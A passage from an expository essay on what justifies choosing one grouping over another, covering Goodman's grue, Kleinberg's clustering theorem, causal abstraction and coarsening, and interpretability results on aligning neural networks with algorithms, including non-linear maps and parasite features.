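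No number of rolls of the biased die used earlier would justify preferring odd/even to every other partition. The odd faces have a total probability of 0.6, and so do faces 3, 4 and 5, because faces 1 and 4 are equally likely. The partition {3,4,5}, {1,2,6} therefore has the same probabilities, entropy and distance from a fair die as odd/even. The search finds odd/even because its list of features includes remainders after division by 2. Symmetry in general doesn't justify the preference either, since every partition arises from some symmetry.

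Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about everyday objects. Murphy and Medin pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers have endlessly many attributes in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms and less than 10,001 kilograms, and neither can hear well. We can call them dissimilar only if we decide that such attributes don't matter.

### Grue and natural kinds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a related problem about prediction in the 1950s. Call an object "grue" if people first examine it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged:

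| | Examined before 2050 | Not examined before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Grue | Bleen |
| Blue | Bleen | Grue |

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect emeralds first examined in 2051 to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue. Green/blue and grue/bleen are two partitions of the same table, and all the data come from the column where they agree.

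The date in the definition of "grue" is a reason to reject it only if we take "green" and "blue" as basic. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. Goodman instead favored "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have successfully used it in many past predictions. This describes our practice accurately but gives little guidance about new concepts, which have no history of use.

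W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that we can project a regularity when it concerns a natural kind, and that people are born with a sense of which things belong together. He explained the success of this sense by natural selection, since animals that generalized badly tended to die before they could reproduce. This gives us reason to trust our sense of similarity about fruit and tigers, but much less reason to trust it about chemical elements or neural network activations, which our ancestors never had to sort. Quine accepted that science gradually replaces the innate standards with better ones.

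David Lewis argued in 1983 that a small minority of properties are natural regardless of what people think, and that sharing them makes things really alike. Physicists aim to discover the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of these. "Grue" is then less natural than "green", because its definition includes everything in the definition of "green" and more. This solves Goodman's puzzle in principle, but a definition of "bird" or "major triad" in terms of mass and charge would be far too long to write down or compare with those of rival concepts.

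Information lattice learning defends its seed functions by appeal to Core Knowledge, which resembles Quine's reply, and prefers short combinations of them, which resembles Lewis's. Neither prevented the cell of argon, potassium and calcium. That cell is much like "grue" because its rule fits every compound in the data but fails once the data include bromine.

### Kleinberg's theorem

A clustering algorithm begins with more information than Watanabe allowed, because the user supplies distances between the points. The distances already give some properties more weight than others, yet they still don't determine the partition. Jon Kleinberg showed this in 2002 with three requirements that a clustering method might reasonably meet:

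- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same positive number, as when we change from miles to kilometres, leaves the partition the same.
- **Richness:** for every partition of the points, some set of distances makes the method produce it.
- **Consistency:** if we shorten distances within the method's clusters and lengthen distances between them, the partition stays the same. Some distances may also remain unchanged.

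Kleinberg proved that no method meets all three conditions for two or more points. Suppose we have four notes. By richness, there is a table of distances, D, for which the method leaves each note in its own cluster, and another, E, for which it puts all four in one cluster. If we multiply E by a number large enough that every distance in it exceeds the corresponding distance in D, scale invariance requires the method to still put all four notes together. But we can also get this enlarged table by lengthening the distances between the separate clusters in D, so consistency requires the method to keep the notes apart, which is a contradiction.

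Any two of the requirements are compatible. Kleinberg demonstrated this with agglomerative clustering, using the distance between the nearest members of two clusters and changing only the rule for when to stop:

| The method stops merging when | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|
| It reaches a fixed number of clusters | Richness |
| The next merge would span more than a fixed distance | Scale invariance |
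| The next merge would span more than a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

Clustering methods that fix the number of clusters lack richness, but few users would consider this a serious problem. k-means is one such method, and Kleinberg showed that it also fails consistency.

Consistency is the most doubtful of the three requirements. Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and a method reports the clusters {0,1,2,3} and {100}. The points then move to 0.9, 1, 2, 2.1 and 102. Every distance between the clusters has grown, and the distances within the larger cluster have shrunk or stayed the same. The larger cluster now consists of two tight pairs, so a sensible method might well report three clusters, but consistency requires it to report the same two as before.

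Margareta Ackerman and Shai Ben-David used this weakness in a 2008 reply. They proposed requirements for a quality measure, which scores any partition of the points, rather than for a method that outputs one partition. In their version of consistency, moving the points from the old positions to the new ones must not lower the score of the original two-cluster partition, but the three-cluster partition may then score higher. They proved that all their requirements are compatible and gave several measures that meet them.

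The reply shows that Kleinberg's theorem does not make a theory of clustering impossible. But it doesn't establish a single correct partition, because two measures that both meet the requirements can rank the same partitions differently.

### Grouping values by their effects

A causal criterion is more definite. We put two values of a variable in the same cell only if setting the variable to either value would have the same effect on some outcome. If X is the variable and Y the outcome, x and x′ count as the same when

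P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′)).

The "do" means that someone sets X from outside, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. Having equal effects is an equivalence relation, so the condition determines a partition. The idea resembles Myhill–Nerode equivalence, which groups strings by their valid continuations instead of grouping values by their effects.

In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol to show what goes wrong when a grouping breaks this rule. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, ignoring minor components. In the usual textbook account, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. A total of 200 could be 140 LDL and 60 HDL, or 160 and 40, and these carry different risks. "Raise total cholesterol by 20" is therefore an ambiguous instruction. One diet might raise the total through HDL and do no harm, while another raises it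 equally through LDL and causes heart attacks. Researchers who recorded only totals would think that studies of the two diets contradicted each other.

Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks in trials, so HDL may be more a sign of low risk than a cause of it. The example still holds, because it requires only that LDL and HDL have different effects. Total cholesterol can also be a useful predictor across a population but a poor description of what a treatment should change.

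### From observed groups to causal groups

Testing the effect of every value separately is often impossible. Photographs, for example, are far too numerous. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt proved in 2015 that researchers can first do much of the sorting using ordinary observations. Their causal coarsening theorem concerns images that may influence some behaviour, where hidden factors may affect both the images and the behaviour.

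Here is an invented example. A screen shows a mouse a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. The mouse presses a lever with probability 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a vertical bar. A bell also rings half the time, adding 0.3. The horizontal bar has no effect on the mouse, but it appears 80% of the time when the bell rings and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The vertical bar appears independently of both. An observer who can't hear the bell would find these probabilities:

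| Image | Probability of a press when observed | Probability when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| Both bars | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Vertical only | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Horizontal only | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The observational partition puts images together if the behaviour is equally likely after each, which gives four cells here. The causal partition uses the last column and has two cells, one for images with a vertical bar and one for images without. It is coarser than the observational partition, and the theorem guarantees that it is coarser or equal in almost all cases. In practice, the bars could have thousands of positions and thicknesses. Researchers could sort these images into four cells by observation, then run one experiment per cell to see which cells to merge.

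"Almost all" excludes exact coincidences. If the vertical bar added 0.18 instead of 0.5, the mouse would press with probability 0.34 after either bar alone. Grouping images by observed probabilities would then put these two together, although they have different effects. Such a coincidence requires one number to have exactly the right value, and under the theorem these cases have a total probability of zero when the numbers vary continuously.

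With real data, researchers can only estimate the probabilities, so they have to treat images as equivalent when their estimates are close enough. But closeness is not transitive, since image A can be close to B and B close to C without A being close to C. Researchers then need a cut-off or clustering method to draw the boundaries, which brings back part of the choice that the causal criterion seemed to remove.

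### Grouping variables as well as values

Many abstractions merge several variables into one. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe these with two levels of partition. A study of diet might record the restaurant, the dish, its carbohydrate, fat and protein in grams, and the customer's body mass index. We first group variables, putting carbohydrate, fat and protein in one cluster and leaving out the restaurant. We then partition the possible values of that cluster, for example by calories:

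calories = 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein.

Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein both give 20 calories, so they fall in the same cell. The grouping of variables must also preserve the direction of causation, so no causal path may leave a cluster and return to it.

Calories are easy to calculate, but whether grouping foods by calories is causally sound depends on how the body responds to them. If equal calories of protein and carbohydrate affected weight differently, the calorie partition would fail in the same way as total cholesterol.

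Even with a sound partition, observed frequencies can be misleading. In another example from Xia and Bareinboim, a drug comes in two doses and helps only people from wealthy backgrounds, who are also more likely to take both doses. The partition separates patients who took both doses from everyone else, and it is sound because taking one dose has the same effect as taking none. About 85% of the patients who took both doses recovered, but only 50% would recover if doctors made everyone take both. A rule based on the observed frequencies would therefore greatly overstate the drug's benefit.

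### When a group mixes different effects

People often want to use a grouping that breaks the causal condition. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement the abstract invariance condition, and point out that it is hard to check because researchers rarely know the true causal model. They propose a way to define effects for groups that violate it. Their example has three insurance plans, which two companies sell in different proportions:

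| Plan | Price | Claims approved | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | Cheap | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | Expensive | 90% | 50% | 50% |

"Give the customer a cheap plan" could mean plan 1 or plan 2, with very different results. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as a random choice among the cheap plans, in the proportions that each company normally sells them. At company 1, four out of five cheap plans are plan 1, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2 it is 0.26. If half the customers use each company, the overall figure is 0.50. (The paper prints 0.596, because the calculation weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3 although the model gives them equal weight.)

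Special lifting in information lattice learning would divide the cell evenly between its two members, giving 0.50 at both companies. Keeping the usual proportions is more accurate here but requires knowing them.

This method makes the effect of "cheap" well defined, but the simplified model needs an extra arrow directly from company to approval. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The simplified model needs the extra arrow because knowing the company helps us guess which cheap plan the customer has. The effect of "cheap" is also less stable than the effect of plan 1 or plan 2. If company 1 changed its mix of cheap plans, the figure of 0.74 would change, even though no plan had become better or worse.

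The causal partition for approvals would put plans 1 and 3 together and leave plan 2 by itself. A regulator investigating rejected claims would want that grouping. A customer on a small budget has good reason to group by price, even though that puts together plans that affect approvals differently.

### Aligning networks with algorithms

Researchers also use causal groupings to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network must decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm first checks each pair and then compares the two results. A trained network might work this way, or it might get the right answers another way.

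Causal abstraction makes this question precise. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states a standard definition, which has the same two levels of grouping as the calorie example. A partition assigns a group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables and puts the neurons that correspond to no variable in a separate cell. For each variable's group, a map then assigns activations to values of that variable, and activations assigned the same value form a cell.

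*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small hand-built network as an example. Two of its neurons compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) for the first pair of inputs, a and b. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the neurons output (0,0) when the inputs match and (1,0) or (0,1) when they differ. The next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons, so (1,0) and (0,1) have the same effect on the rest of the network. We can therefore group them as "different" and treat the two neurons together as the variable "do a and b match?"

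To test such a correspondence in a trained network, researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations for one variable with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Trained networks usually spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers transform the activations with a reversible map, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and then reverse the map. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction matters a great deal, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require it.

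### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the maps, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- from every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
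- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The result covers swaps of values that actual inputs, or earlier swaps, can produce. Roughly, the proof relies on different inputs having different activations, so that the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore look up what the algorithm would compute for that input and put the answer in its own coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map sends the result to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The third condition ensures that such activations exist. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and uses the network for storage.

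The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that randomly initialized transformers almost always meet the second, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

They then tried to learn such maps. One experiment used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm determines which of two word orders the names follow and picks the name accordingly. With a flexible non-linear map, it aligned almost perfectly with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task at all, so the alignment was not evidence of how they worked. With linear maps, alignment was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

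On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps fitted the first layers of a small trained network better than the third. This difference between layers, which had seemed to locate the algorithm's variables, disappeared with non-linear maps. The method failed on an algorithm that copies the first object before doing anything else. Accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because the learned maps were not powerful enough.

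Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network represents in another way, but if we allow all maps, success is uninformative. Non-uniqueness is a problem even when the algorithm is fixed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, another 2026 paper, notes that a network and an algorithm can have more than one valid alignment.

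### Replies to the result

The 2025 experiments provide part of the reply. The perfect alignments held up on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names had not occurred in training. We would expect this failure from a map that had only memorized what to do with "Juana" and "Kristi", but not from one that had found a general variable for word order.

Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on generalization. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that under loose definitions almost any physical object carries out any computation. They accept the conclusion in a minimal sense. If a map gives complete control over a network in terms of an algorithm, they are willing to say that the network implements that algorithm. But they argue that an implementation need not explain much, because a good explanation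 should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who succeeds at the task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she really checks each pair and compares the results, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. An alignment built from a table of past cases doesn't support that prediction. On this view, linear maps are somewhat preferable because later parts of a network can easily read information in that form, though Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

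*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting maps to linear ones is not enough, because a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose one neuron, g, is −3 when a sentence is about a man and 3 when it is about a woman, but nothing later in the network uses g. Another neuron, n, makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1.

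We can now transform the two neurons into their sum, n + g, and their difference, n − g. For the man, the sum is −4 and the difference is 2. For the woman, the sum is 2. If we give the man's sentence the woman's sum and keep its own difference, reversing the transformation gives n = 2 and g = 0, and the verb becomes plural. Although g has no connection to the verb, this result makes it look as if the network uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

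The researchers found such "parasite features" in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The carry feature in addition matters more than the odd grammar example because other researchers had considered it plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one and gives 91. Swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. A learned map produced such changes in Llama-3.1-8B, but when the researchers removed the two directions it used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They could also make the same signal change answers by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying.

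The small drop in accuracy is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Together with the other measurements, however, it strongly suggests that the map created the connection. Even when an alignment passes intervention tests, researchers therefore still need to check whether the network uses the same connection without intervention.

### What can justify a restriction

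Every method in this section works only after someone has ruled out most of the possible groupings or maps. The proposed reasons for doing so serve different purposes, and some are much easier to test than others.

When the rules are meant for people to read, a good reason to choose a partition is that it matches innate or widely shared ways of seeing. A partition by order or by odd and even numbers is easier to explain than one by an arbitrary list. But a grouping that is easy to understand can still be wrong, since people find it natural to class whales with fish.

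An advantage of simplicity is that a computer can measure it once someone has chosen a language. "Green" is simpler than "grue" in our language but more complicated in the language of someone raised on "grue". For general-purpose programming languages, the difference in description length is limited, because a program that translates between them has a fixed length. This limit helps when descriptions are very long, but a tag in information lattice learning has only a few steps, and the translating program could easily be longer than the tag. Entropy doesn't depend on the choice of language but, as the biased die showed, it can't distinguish odd/even from {3,4,5}, {1,2,6}.

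Prediction is a better test because the designers of a method can't settle the result in advance. New elements refuted the rule about argon, potassium and calcium, and new names showed that the alignments had been memorized. The weakness of prediction is that many groupings always fit the existing data equally well. Nobody can test green against grue before 2050, so until then we have to rely on simplicity or past experience.

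A causal test requires more than prediction, and it is the right test for anyone who plans to act on a grouping. Doctors need to know what will happen if they change someone's cholesterol, which they may not learn from a good predictor. However, the test can be expensive or unethical, and the cells it produces may not have a short description. For example, the photographs that make a mouse press a lever might have nothing in common that a person could name.

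The user's purpose determines which outcome the causal or predictive test should use. Once that outcome is chosen, the grouping no longer depends on the user's preferences. The regulator and the customer have different reasons to group insurance plans, but for both of them, plans 1 and 3 have the same effect on approved claims, while plans 1 and 2 have different effects.

Information lattice learning is designed to find "what makes an X an X" without reference to an outcome, which is one reason it depends so heavily on its seed functions and its limit on entropy. For music, researchers could easily add an outcome by replacing a chord in a Bach chorale with another from the same cell and asking listeners whether the passage still sounds right. If the chords in a cell can replace one another, there would be a reason to group them that does not depend on the seed functions.
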